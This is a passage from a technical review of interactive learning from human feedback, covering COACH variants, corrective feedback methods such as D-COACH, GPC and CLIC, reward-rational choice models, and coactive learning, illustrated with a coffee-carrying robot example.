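TAMER and Advise both assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without walking through a patch of green squares. A bad dog walked straight through the patch, a middling dog took an unnecessarily long route around it, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. After each step, participants moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

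Each participant watched three rounds. The dog was bad, middling or good in the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, and always middling in the third. Its behaviour followed a script, so the feedback had no effect on it. The researchers compared the three groups' marks for the first step of the third round, which was the same for every group.

An advantage would change similarly. The coffee robot's right-hand detour is worth 6. Its advantage is +4 if the robot nearly always goes straight over the laptop, which is worth 2, but −4 once the robot has learned to go left, which is worth 10.

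| Usual behaviour before the middling choice | Mean feedback on the dog's step | Advantage of the robot's right-hand detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | about +4 |
| Middling | −18.3 | about 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | about −4 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. This is stronger evidence than the earlier observation that trainers give less praise as training goes on, which might only mean that they get tired. But people's marks didn't fully match an advantage, which would be near zero for a dog that was as mediocre as before. People gave that dog the harshest marks of all, although the difference between −18.3 and −10.8 wasn't statistically significant. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what they had seen before. The study shows that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but not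 that people's marks are advantages.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback is also good teaching. Animal trainers learn to reward a rough approximation of the desired behaviour, then stop rewarding it once the animal can do better. They also praise big improvements more than small ones. Advantages follow the same pattern. The advantage of the best action falls to zero as the learner settles on it, so the teacher can gradually stop giving feedback.

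### The convergent COACH update

Many reinforcement learners have two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In convergent COACH, the person takes the place of the critic. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and let ∇π(s, a) be the direction in which changing them raises the probability of action a fastest. After feedback f on that action, the algorithm changes them by

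Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones.

Suppose the coffee robot goes straight half the time and takes each detour a quarter of the time. It stores one number for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's number. With a large learning rate of 1, a single +1 for going left raises the probability of going left from 25% to 52% and lowers the probability of going straight from 50% to 30%. If the robot already goes left 90% of the time, the same +1 raises that probability only to 91%.

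If the feedback really is the advantage, the updates improve the policy on average. The robot takes action a with probability π(s, a), which cancels the division, so the average update in a state is proportional to

Σₐ ∇π(s, a) × A(s, a)

By the policy gradient theorem, following this direction across the states that the agent visits increases its expected reward. Feedback equal to Q would give the same direction on average, because Q differs from the advantage only by V(s), which is the same for every action, and the changes in the action probabilities cancel out because the probabilities sum to 1. The process converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. However, to give exact advantages, the teacher would have to know the learner's policy, which a person can only estimate by watching. Methods that compute an advantage from a user's written comment to a language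 model use similar updates.

A practical version of the algorithm also has to handle late and infrequent feedback. It assigns each press to what the agent was doing a fixed fraction of a second earlier, and it uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

With λ at 0, a press affects only one action. As λ approaches 1, the same press also affects actions from further back.

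### Matching the learner to the teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues compared convergent COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward and tries to maximise its total. The agents had to cross a grid without taking a shortcut through penalised squares. Simulated teachers used one of three styles, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and style 99 times.

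Some teachers gave feedback only on results, with +5 at the goal and −1 in a penalised square. Q-learning did well with this feedback, and TAMER sometimes failed. Convergent COACH also did poorly with λ at 0, but learned reasonable behaviour with λ at 0.9. Other teachers gave +1 for each correct action, and both TAMER and convergent COACH did well with that. Q-learning did badly because it learned to avoid ending the round and keep receiving positive feedback.

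When teachers gave exact advantages, convergent COACH did best. Q-learning still failed after 100 rounds in 14% of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29%. But in this test, the paper's formula for TAMER adds up all the marks for an action instead of moving a prediction toward the latest mark, so the TAMER result may not apply to the original algorithm.

They then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. A +1 or −1 mainly affected roughly the last half-second of behaviour. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so actions from nearly four minutes earlier still received half weight. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. For one task, the trainer first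 taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4 for the whole sequence. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps. It also tended to forget what it had learned earlier, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which rewarding the correct behaviour caused the forgetting. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying still, it drove forward.

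In TAMER, a positive mark can make an action less likely. Suppose the predicted mark is 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A mark of +1 for staying is lower than predicted, so with a step size α of 0.5 the prediction falls from 4 to 2.5, and driving forward now has the higher prediction. In convergent COACH, any positive mark makes the action more likely.

The problem depends on marks of different sizes. If the owner has only a "right" button worth +1 and a "wrong" button worth −1, and the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action, no estimate can rise above 1, so another "right" can't lower it. TAMER is therefore less prone to this problem with two buttons than the TurtleBot demonstration suggests. The demonstration also involved a single expert trainer, who deliberately gave the kind of feedback that convergent COACH is designed for.

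### Learning from a screen in fifteen minutes

The TurtleBot's policy was a simple formula applied to hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted the algorithm to neural networks that learn from raw images. Such networks usually need far more feedback than a person will give, so the adapted version, Deep COACH, uses several methods to reduce the amount needed.

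Before any teaching begins, part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the agent's surroundings. The researchers then freeze that part, so the teacher's feedback has to train only two small layers. The agent also stores each piece of feedback with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and learns from these examples repeatedly. Another term in the update keeps the probabilities of the actions close together. Because the agent always takes the most probable action, a few pieces of feedback are enough to change what it does, and the teacher can see that the feedback is working.

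Two of Deep COACH's developers taught agents in the video game Minecraft, which they slowed down to give themselves time to react. The two tasks were to find a gold block in a room and to walk clockwise around the room's edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The original COACH algorithm couldn't reliably find the block, and it sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the teacher did. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to find the block but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On the walking task, it often stopped and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned, whereas Deep COACH usually recovered from its lapses.

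The teachers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, as we would expect if feedback reflects the advantage, but they had also built an algorithm on that idea. Arumugam and colleagues didn't test ordinary users, and they ran only five trials of one task and three of the other. The theory also assumes that the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy. Deep COACH instead always takes the most probable action, which makes its behaviour easier for a teacher to interpret but means that the convergence proof no longer applies.

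### When the teacher means something else

A learner can't tell from a button press whether it represents an advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three types of feedback: advantages, immediate rewards, and a binary signal that is 1 when an action matches the desired policy and 0 otherwise. They argue that convergent COACH can behave suboptimally under the last two. Their conclusion also lists advantages, but in their detailed analysis they accept the original convergence argument for that case.

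This happens because the algorithm ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for a reward of 10 and nothing more. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. If the teacher cares mostly about immediate results and γ is 0.3, going left is worth 7, so the agent should go right. Convergent COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left.

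Their repair, episodic COACH, starts a new trace in each episode and doesn't let it fade. It also gives feedback that arrives t steps into the episode a weight of γ to the power t:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

When the feedback is immediate rewards, each action now receives credit for all the discounted rewards that follow it, as in a standard policy-gradient algorithm. When the feedback is advantages, the later feedback averages to zero and only the advantage of the action itself remains. Shah and colleagues prove that the method converges for all three types of feedback, and it earned high rewards with each in a simulated grid of 100 squares.

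The proof for 1s and 0s assumes that the feedback never ends, and this gap matters in practice. The coffee robot's task ends when it hands over the cup. Three correct moves and a correct delivery earn four 1s, for a discounted total of about 3.9 at γ = 0.99. If the robot instead makes the three correct moves, swings back over the laptop for a 0 and repeats the cycle indefinitely, the total is about 75. An agent that maximises the discounted total will therefore circle instead of delivering the coffee, as it does when it treats praise as reward.

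Setting λ to 0 in the original algorithm removes this incentive, because each press then affects only the move it judges. That is why convergent COACH did well in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid when the teacher praised each correct action. It did badly when the teacher commented only on results, because the +5 at the goal didn't affect the earlier moves that led there. How long the trace should be depends on whether the owner is judging the last move or the whole trip, and a press of "right" could mean either.

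## How does an agent learn from a correction that gives only a direction?

Directional corrections, such as a nudge to the left, are useful in robotics because most robot actions are continuous, meaning the robot chooses a speed or an angle from a range rather than a short list. An owner who sees the cup approaching the laptop knows the arm should swing further left, but probably couldn't name the best sideways speed.

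In 2015, Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced corrective COACH, which learns from such signals without a reward. For each dimension of the action, such as sideways speed or height, the person can signal +1 for "more" or −1 for "less". Silence counts as 0 and changes nothing.

### From a nudge to a number

Suppose the arm's steering at the edge of the laptop is a number from −1 (hard right) to 1 (hard left), and the best value is 0.45. The robot steers at 0.10 and its owner signals "left", so h is +1. The algorithm assumes that every error has the same size, e, which the designer chooses before teaching starts. With e at 0.2, the robot's new target is

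target = a + h × e = 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30

Corrective COACH then moves the policy part of the way to the target. To decide how far, it learns a second function, H(s), which predicts the correction the person will give in state s. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Observe the state, compute the action and carry it out.
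2. If the person gives no correction, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, move the prediction H(s) some way toward the person's signal h.
4. Set the step size α to the absolute value of H(s), plus a small constant so that learning never stops completely.
5. Adjust the policy so that its action in this state moves in the direction h, by an amount proportional to α × e.

If H starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way toward each new signal, and we ignore the small constant, four "left" signals in a row take the steering from 0.10 to 0.16, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.55. The steps get longer because the signals agree. The last step overshoots, so the owner signals "right" twice, which brings the steering back to 0.50 and then 0.47. These steps are shorter because a person who alternates between "left" and "right" is probably making fine adjustments. The earliest corrections have little effect, and Wout and colleagues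 suspect that this is why corrective COACH was slow to start learning when they tested it on balancing a pole on a cart.

### Remembering corrections

The original policy is a weighted sum of features that a designer must choose by hand. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) replaces this sum with a neural network that can learn from camera images. This version is called D-COACH or Deep COACH, a name it shares with a different algorithm that learns from praise and criticism in Minecraft.

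D-COACH has no model of the person's corrections. It stores each state with its target in a memory called a replay buffer. After each correction, it trains the network on the new target and a random sample of old ones. It also trains on old targets at regular intervals between corrections. When the buffer is full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

In tests with a simulated teacher, agents with a buffer learned more from a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time than agents without one learned from a perfect teacher. Ten people trained agents after about five minutes of practice, and these agents learned much faster than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a car-racing game, one experienced teacher trained an agent for about 75 minutes. The agent then averaged 903 points on random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. The researchers made the controls easier for human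 teachers by linking the dimensions of the action. For example, "forward" meant both more acceleration and less braking.

### When old corrections become wrong

A stored target is only an improvement on what the robot was doing at the time of the correction, so as the robot gets better, following an old target eventually makes it worse. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, contrast this with DAgger, an imitation algorithm in which an expert supplies the best action for each state the learner reaches. Those actions stay correct as the learner improves.

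In the example, the buffer contains the target 0.30 from the owner's first correction. Further corrections bring the steering to 0.45, and the owner stops signalling. The robot then samples the old target during routine training and treats 0.45 as 0.15 too high. If the update closes half the gap, the steering falls to 0.375. The owner has to signal "left" again, although none of the earlier corrections was mistaken.

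D-COACH limits the damage from contradictory corrections by keeping the buffer small, with room for 200 corrections in the pole-balancing task and 1,000 in the racing game. But López Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, points out that neural networks tend to forget skills they are no longer trained on. With a small buffer, a robot that trains only on recent corrections to the delivery may forget how to pick up the cup. The designer has to balance the risk of contradictory corrections against the risk of forgetting, which is harder in long tasks that need many corrections.

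### Replacing the old target

Gaussian Process Coach (GPC), developed by Wout and colleagues, is one way to avoid this problem. A Gaussian process predicts a value from similar examples and estimates its uncertainty, which is high where there are few examples nearby. GPC uses one Gaussian process for the policy and another to predict the person's correction for each combination of state and action. When a new correction arrives, the new target replaces any close example the policy already has. Otherwise, the policy would average the two targets. In the coffee example, the owner's next correction, at 0.30, would replace the stored 0.30 with a higher target.

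GPC also has no fixed error size e. It moves the action by the sum of its two models' uncertainties and a small constant. Repeated "left" signals keep moving the arm to values that the owner hasn't commented on, where uncertainty is high, so the steps stay large. Once the owner alternates between "left" and "right", the arm returns to values the owner has already commented on, and the steps shrink. The agent can also request feedback on actions where its uncertainty is high. In simulated pole-balancing, the adjustable steps and the requests each sped up learning, and combining them worked best.

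With simulated teachers whose corrections were wrong 0%, 10% or 20% of the time, GPC learned faster than corrective COACH on three control problems. When four people trained both systems, there was no statistically significant difference on the two simpler problems. On the third, landing a spacecraft, corrective COACH failed because its hand-designed features didn't work with so many variables. Corrective COACH had performed badly in the pole-balancing simulations when some corrections were wrong, but people seemed to compensate for its weaknesses by repeating a correction until it had the effect they wanted.

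### Predicting what the person would say now

López Bosque's solution, Batch Deep COACH (BD-COACH), stores the state, the robot's action and the person's signal h in each entry, instead of a target. A second neural network learns from these entries to predict the signal for any action in any state. When BD-COACH revisits a stored state, it computes the action the current policy would take, predicts the person's correction to that action and uses the prediction to set a new target.

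Suppose the owner has signalled "left" at 0.10 and 0.30, and "right" at 0.60. A network that interpolates between these signals predicts +1 at 0.30, −1 at 0.60 and 0 at the midpoint, 0.45. A robot that steers at 0.45 therefore gets a target of 0.45 and stays where it is. But BD-COACH stores nothing when the owner is silent, so it has no examples of actions that needed no correction. If the owner had only signalled "left", the network might also predict +1 at 0.45 and move the arm to 0.65.

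López Bosque compared BD-COACH with D-COACH on three simulated robot-arm tasks: sliding a puck, opening a drawer and pressing a button. The simulated teacher made no mistakes. Describing positions in absolute coordinates made the tasks harder. D-COACH's success rate then fell by about 20 percentage points on all three tasks, while BD-COACH's fell by about 5 points on the puck and drawer tasks. However, the results give only weak support to the idea that stale targets caused D-COACH's drop. Making D-COACH's buffer ten times larger should have made its targets much staler, but this had only a small effect in the easier version of the tasks. BD-COACH also needed as many corrections as D-COACH on two of the three tasks.

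The thesis also reports tests with a human teacher and a real robot arm. After one hour of teaching, with about 7,300 correction signals, the arm pushed a box to a target about 80% of the time. In another task, the arm had to push a box along a table, move round its corner and push it between two walls. After 36 attempts, it succeeded every time. López Bosque didn't test any other method on the real arm.

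### Storing a set of acceptable actions

A correction of "left" at 0.10 means that the correct answer is probably somewhere to the left of 0.10, not that it is 0.30. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) presents CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), an algorithm first released in 2025 that stores the correction in this looser form.

In its simplest form, CLIC accepts every action that is closer to the target than to the robot's original action. The midpoint between 0.10 and 0.30 is 0.20, so the first correction accepts everything above 0.20, including 0.45. When the robot reaches 0.45 and replays this correction, nothing pulls it back. Later corrections narrow the range:

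| Robot's steering | Signal | Target | Actions that CLIC accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Left | 0.30 | Above 0.20 |
| 0.30 | Left | 0.50 | Above 0.40 |
| 0.60 | Right | 0.40 | Below 0.50 |

Only values between 0.40 and 0.50 satisfy all three corrections. Li and colleagues prove that, in a state with a single region of best actions, repeated corrections eventually leave only the best actions if three conditions hold. The policy must have some chance of choosing actions in the range that remains, the teacher must have some chance of correcting any action that isn't good enough, and every correction must be consistent with at least one of the best actions.

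A correct signal can break the last condition if e is too large. Suppose the robot steers at 0.50 and its owner, who wants 0.45, correctly signals "right". The target is 0.30 and the midpoint is 0.40, so CLIC accepts only values below 0.40 and excludes the one the owner wants. The designer can reduce this risk by moving the boundary closer to the original action, for example to 0.48, which is one tenth of the way from 0.50 to the target. In the simulated experiments, e was 0.2 and the teacher gave a correction only when the robot's action was more than 0.2 away from its own, so accurate directions could not cause this problem, but they might if they came from a person who makes fine adjustments.

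When an action has several dimensions, half of all possible actions is too many to accept, because "left" would also cover movements that go mostly up and only slightly left. CLIC therefore narrows the half to a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. A narrower cone gives the robot more information but tolerates less error in the correction. When a robot had to place a square nut on a peg using accurate feedback, performance fell once the cone's opening angle exceeded 120°. With feedback that pointed 45° away from the right direction, performance fell when the angle was below 90°, because the cone could then miss the best action.

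If the person supplies a complete action, for instance by taking over the controls, CLIC can use a ball around that action instead. A ball doesn't work for directions because, with the usual setting, a ball around the target 0.30 would cover only the values from 0.20 to 0.40.

### Turning the set into a policy

CLIC does not store the overlap of all these sets. It trains the policy to put more probability on the actions that each correction accepts. The boundary is soft, so that an action just outside it isn't ruled out completely. For the correction from 0.10 to 0.30, an action's score is

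score = sigmoid( (distance from 0.10 − distance from 0.30) / T )

where T sets how soft the boundary is. The algorithm samples actions from the current policy, multiplies each action's probability by its score and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It then trains the policy toward these new probabilities. Here is the calculation for three possible actions, with T at 0.1:

| Steering | Current probability | Score | New probability |
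| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.12 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.88 | 53% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 0.88 | 35% |

The correction makes 0.10 much less likely but doesn't favour 0.30 over 0.45, since their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2. Advise uses the same kind of multiplication to combine "right" and "wrong" labels with an agent's own policy. Multiplying by the current probabilities also preserves what the policy has learned from earlier corrections. When Li and colleagues treated all the sampled actions as equally likely before the correction, CLIC did much worse.

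### Why not copy the target or compare two actions?

Li and colleagues argue that using a set is a compromise between two common ways to learn from a correction. One is to copy the target, as D-COACH does, which treats 0.30 as right and every other value, even 0.31, as wrong. A simple policy that outputs one action per state can average out random errors in its targets. But many modern robots use more flexible policies that can represent several good options at once, such as going round an obstacle on either side. These policies can fit each inaccurate target separately, and so learn the errors along with the task.

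The alternative is a pairwise preference, which records only that 0.30 is better than 0.10. A flexible policy could satisfy it by giving 0.30 a 2% chance, giving 0.10 a 1% chance and swinging hard right the other 97% of the time. A policy with a single peak can make 0.30 more likely than 0.10 only by moving its peak above 0.20, which is the same boundary that CLIC draws. The argument against pairwise preferences is therefore strongest for flexible policies with continuous actions.

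A small experiment illustrates both problems. The researchers gave each method six or seven inaccurate corrections in a single state with a two-dimensional action, and repeated this with ten datasets. Copying produced a separate peak at each human action. The pairwise method gave high probability to large areas for which it had no data. CLIC's preferred action was close to the true best one, and its results varied little between datasets.

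### Success rates in simulation

Li and colleagues then tested CLIC with a scripted teacher on four simulated tasks, including placing the square nut and lifting an object with two robot arms. The table compares the two versions of CLIC with Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that copies the teacher's actions and can represent several good options. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

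| Feedback | Task | CLIC with cones | CLIC with balls | Diffusion Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate actions | Nut | 93.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| | Two arms | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Actions with random errors | Nut | 92.5% | 85.5% | 0% |
| | Two arms | 84.7% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Actions 45° off course | Nut | 87.0% | 91.0% | 12.5% |
| | Two arms | 96.5% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| Actions for one arm at a time | Two arms | 99.0% | 92.0% | 89.7% |
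| Direction only | Nut | 94.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Two arms | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

CLIC had no clear advantage when the teacher's actions were accurate, because copying them is then the right approach. Its advantage was largest when the feedback contained errors or gave only a direction. Even with accurate actions, PVP, which learns from pairwise preferences, scored 0% on three of the four tasks and 44% on the fourth, pushing a T-shaped block.

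When the teacher corrected one arm at a time, CLIC with cones did better than Diffusion Policy, which also copied whatever the uncorrected arm was doing. But Ambient Diffusion Policy, a variant designed for incomplete data, matched CLIC's 99%. CLIC also benefited from settings suited to each kind of feedback, such as wide cones for inaccurate actions, which a designer couldn't choose as well without knowing how the teacher goes wrong. The published setting for CLIC with balls would shrink the balls to single points under inaccurate feedback, so it's unclear what that version was doing in those tests.

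BD-COACH is a better comparison for the last two rows than Diffusion Policy, which was not designed to learn from directions. It reached 24.3% on the nut and 11.5% with two arms, far below CLIC with cones. But BD-COACH outputs a single action in each state, while the CLIC agents in the table have more flexible policies. Li and colleagues also tested a version of CLIC with a single-peaked policy. It beat BD-COACH on three tasks, by 92.0% to 11.5% with two arms, 89.0% to 69.3% at moving a can and 73.3% to 52.0% at pushing the block. On the nut it reached only 6.5%, compared with 63.4% with accurate actions. Storing sets seems to help in most cases, but part of CLIC's lead on the nut comes from its more flexible policy.

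### On real robots

The researchers also trained a real robot arm to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, using complete actions from a human teacher. In the hardest arrangements, tested from ten starting positions, CLIC succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for Diffusion Policy and 10% for another copying method. The other methods did about as well as CLIC in the easy arrangements, though they learned more slowly. CLIC had collected the data during its own training, which might have given it an advantage, but a new copy of CLIC trained afterwards on the same data did about as well.

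The main test of directional corrections was a task in which the robot arm had to catch a ball swinging on a string. The ball moved too fast for the teacher to demonstrate a catch with the available controls, but the teacher could still signal changes to the arm's movement or grip timing. After 74 minutes of training, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and 40% of the time it succeeded on the first. In a third task, pouring marbles from a bottle into a bowl, the teacher supplied complete actions for the first 16 rounds and then switched to directions for small adjustments. The success rate rose from 60% in round 26 to 90% by round 41. The researchers tested only the single-peaked version of CLIC on these two tasks.

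The flexible version needs more computing time. On the nut task, each training step took about 200 milliseconds and choosing an action took 29, compared with 13 and 1 for the single-peaked version. Both versions learn only from corrections, not from the teacher's silence. If the coffee robot already goes round the laptop on most trips, its owner will rarely correct it, and it won't learn from the trips that went well.

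## What does a correction reveal about the person's goal?

Corrective COACH and CLIC learn which way to adjust the robot's actions, but not why the person wanted the change. A robot that had inferred "keep drinks away from the laptop" could plan a new route whenever the laptop moved. To infer that goal, the robot has to treat each correction as evidence about a reward function that only the person knows.

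*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulation of almost the same task. The robot planned to carry a cup of coffee in a straight line, which took it over a laptop, and a simulated person guided it back to their preferred path whenever it strayed too far. One version of the robot copied the corrections, bending its path in the direction of each push and then following the bent path. The other version used the bent path only to estimate how much the person cared about the laptop, and replanned the whole trip from that estimate. It avoided the laptop without help after four corrections. Copying took more corrections and more effort, because each push improved only part of the path.

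A robot can also apply what it infers from a correction to objects that the person hasn't reacted to yet. If someone pushes the robot's arm closer to one table and the robot infers a preference for staying near tables, it will also move closer to the next one.

### A correction as a choice

To learn from a correction, the robot needs a model of how people choose corrections. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that covers many kinds of feedback. They assume that the person picks an option c from a set of options, and that better results are more likely choices:

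P(c) = exp(β × r(result of c)) / Σ exp(β × r(result of c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked, and β measures how reliably they pick the best one. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose the arm is heading over the laptop, and the owner can leave it alone, push it a little to the left or push it far to the left. The robot considers two explanations. If the owner cares about the laptop, the three options are worth 0, 2 and 1. If the owner only wants a short trip, they are worth 0, −1 and −2. The owner pushes a little to the left. With β at 1, someone who cares about the laptop would make this push 67% of the time, and someone who wants a short trip would make it 24% of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the owner cares about the laptop is now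 73%. With β at 3, it would be 95%.

To apply the model to a new kind of feedback, a designer must specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | The route itself |
| Push on the arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly to include the push |
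| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Staying still from now on, or continuing as planned |
| "Right" or "wrong" | The two labels | The robot's route for "right", the route the person expected for "wrong" |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any route that fits the instruction |

For two clips and a β of 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preferences. The other rows give probabilities for the same reward function, so a robot can combine a demonstration, a push and a comparison by multiplying their probabilities, if the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

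The options a person had determine what their signal can reveal about their goal. A demonstration that ends beside the owner is evidence that the owner wants the coffee there, because they could have ended it anywhere. A push bends the robot's route without changing its end point, so it is no evidence about the destination. Similarly, a robot told "do not go into the water" shouldn't respond by standing still. Standing still fits the instruction, but a person who wanted that could have said so, and probably would have.

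When an owner corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the robot's designer has to guess which other pushes the owner could have made, and may guess wrong. Suppose a shelf stops the owner from pushing the arm to the right. If the robot's model includes pushes to the right, the robot will treat a push to the left as evidence that the owner prefers left over right, even though the owner could not have pushed right.

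### Learning from a push

Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues published a method in 2017 that learns from the push instead, and Losey and colleagues later extended it. The method describes each route by a list of features, Φ, such as its distance from the laptop and its height above the desk. The reward of a route is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. The robot knows the features but not the weights, w, and learns them as follows:

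1. Plan the best route for the current weights and start to follow it.
2. When the person pushes the arm, bend the planned route smoothly so that it passes through the new position and keeps the same start and end.
3. Move the weights by the difference between the features of the bent route and those of the original.
4. Plan a new route with the new weights and carry on.

The third step is

w ← w + α [ Φ(corrected route) − Φ(original route) ]

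This formula comes from the choice model. After an approximation, the log probability of a correction is the reward of the corrected route minus the reward of the original, less a penalty for the person's effort. The difference in reward is the weights w multiplied by the difference in features, so the probability rises fastest when the weights move in the direction of the feature difference. The robot also assumes that the true weights are probably close to its initial guess, which limits how far it moves them.

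Suppose the original route scores 0.2 for distance from the laptop and 0.5 for height, and the owner's push raises these scores to 0.6 and 0.7. If α is 1, the weight on distance rises by 0.4 and the weight on height by 0.2. The owner may not have meant to change the height, since it's hard to move a jointed arm in exactly one direction. The robot will still carry the cup higher from now on, and the owner will have to push it back down.

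To reduce such accidents, Losey and colleagues also tested a version that updates only the feature that changed the most, in this case the distance. They simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull the arm toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every feature, and at 3.56 when it updated only one feature per correction. The restriction would slow down a person who wanted to change two things with one push.

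Ten people then taught a real robot arm with seven joints. It had to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table or avoid a laptop, and each trip took 15 seconds. In all three tasks, participants pushed for less time and with less effort when the robot learned from the pushes than when it gave way and returned to its path. The learning robot also followed the desired route more closely. But the test was fairly easy, because the researchers showed participants the desired route in advance, the robot had only one unknown weight to learn in each task, and the comparison robot learned nothing.

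The method also treats each push as separate evidence. But a person may need several pushes to make one change, for example one to lift the arm and another to move it sideways. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the method to connected corrections like these.

### How good does a correction have to be?

People rarely push a robot arm to exactly the right place. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, had already studied what a system can learn from imperfect improvements. In one of their examples, a search engine shows the results A, B, C and D, in that order. If the user clicks on B and D, the system can infer that they would have preferred B, D, A, C. That order is probably not the best possible, but it is better than the original.

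Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, presents the result y that scores highest under its current weights, receives an improved result ȳ from the user and makes the update

w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

where φ(y) is the list of features of y. This is the rule for learning from pushes with α set to 1. The robot's version starts from a model of human choice, whereas the perceptron needs no probabilities.

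Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap in value between the result they received and the best one. If the best route is worth 10, the robot's route is worth 2 and κ is 0.25, the corrected route must be worth at least 4. The algorithm doesn't need to know κ. When a correction falls short of this minimum, their analysis includes the size of the shortfall.

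The regret in each round is the value of the best result minus the value of the one the system presented. If L is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector, then after T rounds

average regret ≤ (average shortfall) / κ + 2L‖w*‖ / (κ√T)

The proof compares two ways of measuring how the weights grow. The system always presents the result it scores highest, so the user's alternative can't score higher under the current weights. This keeps the weight vector's length after T rounds to at most 2L√T. Each correction also moves the weights toward the true ones by an amount equal to the improvement in true value. If these improvements stayed large, the weight vector's length would eventually exceed this limit. The average improvement must therefore shrink, and since each improvement closes a fixed fraction of the gap, the average gap shrinks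 too.

Suppose L and ‖w*‖ are both 1, κ is 0.25 and every correction meets the standard. The bound is then 8/√T, which is 0.4 after 400 rounds and 0.2 after 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Every result in this example has a value between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2 and the bound is uninformative until after round 16. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate for every problem, because each round might depend on a feature that has never come up before. If the user keeps making corrections that fall short of the standard, the first term of the bound stays above zero however long learning lasts.

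Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour meets the basic requirement, using data from 16 students who had answered questions with Google. They moved every result a student clicked to the top of the list and compared the new order with the original, using relevance rankings from five human assessors. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks remained reliable even for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order. The same idea applies to text, where a user's edits supply the improved version.

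*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extends the analysis to mixed feedback. It converts each signal into a penalty for every action the robot could have taken, then applies a standard learning algorithm to the penalties. This lets a replacement action, a choice between two actions and a rough instruction such as "avoid doors" all train the same policy. In simulation, a robot car learned from each of these signals while driving through a house, but the corrections came from computer programs that responded whenever the car's error passed a fixed threshold.

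### Using only the direction
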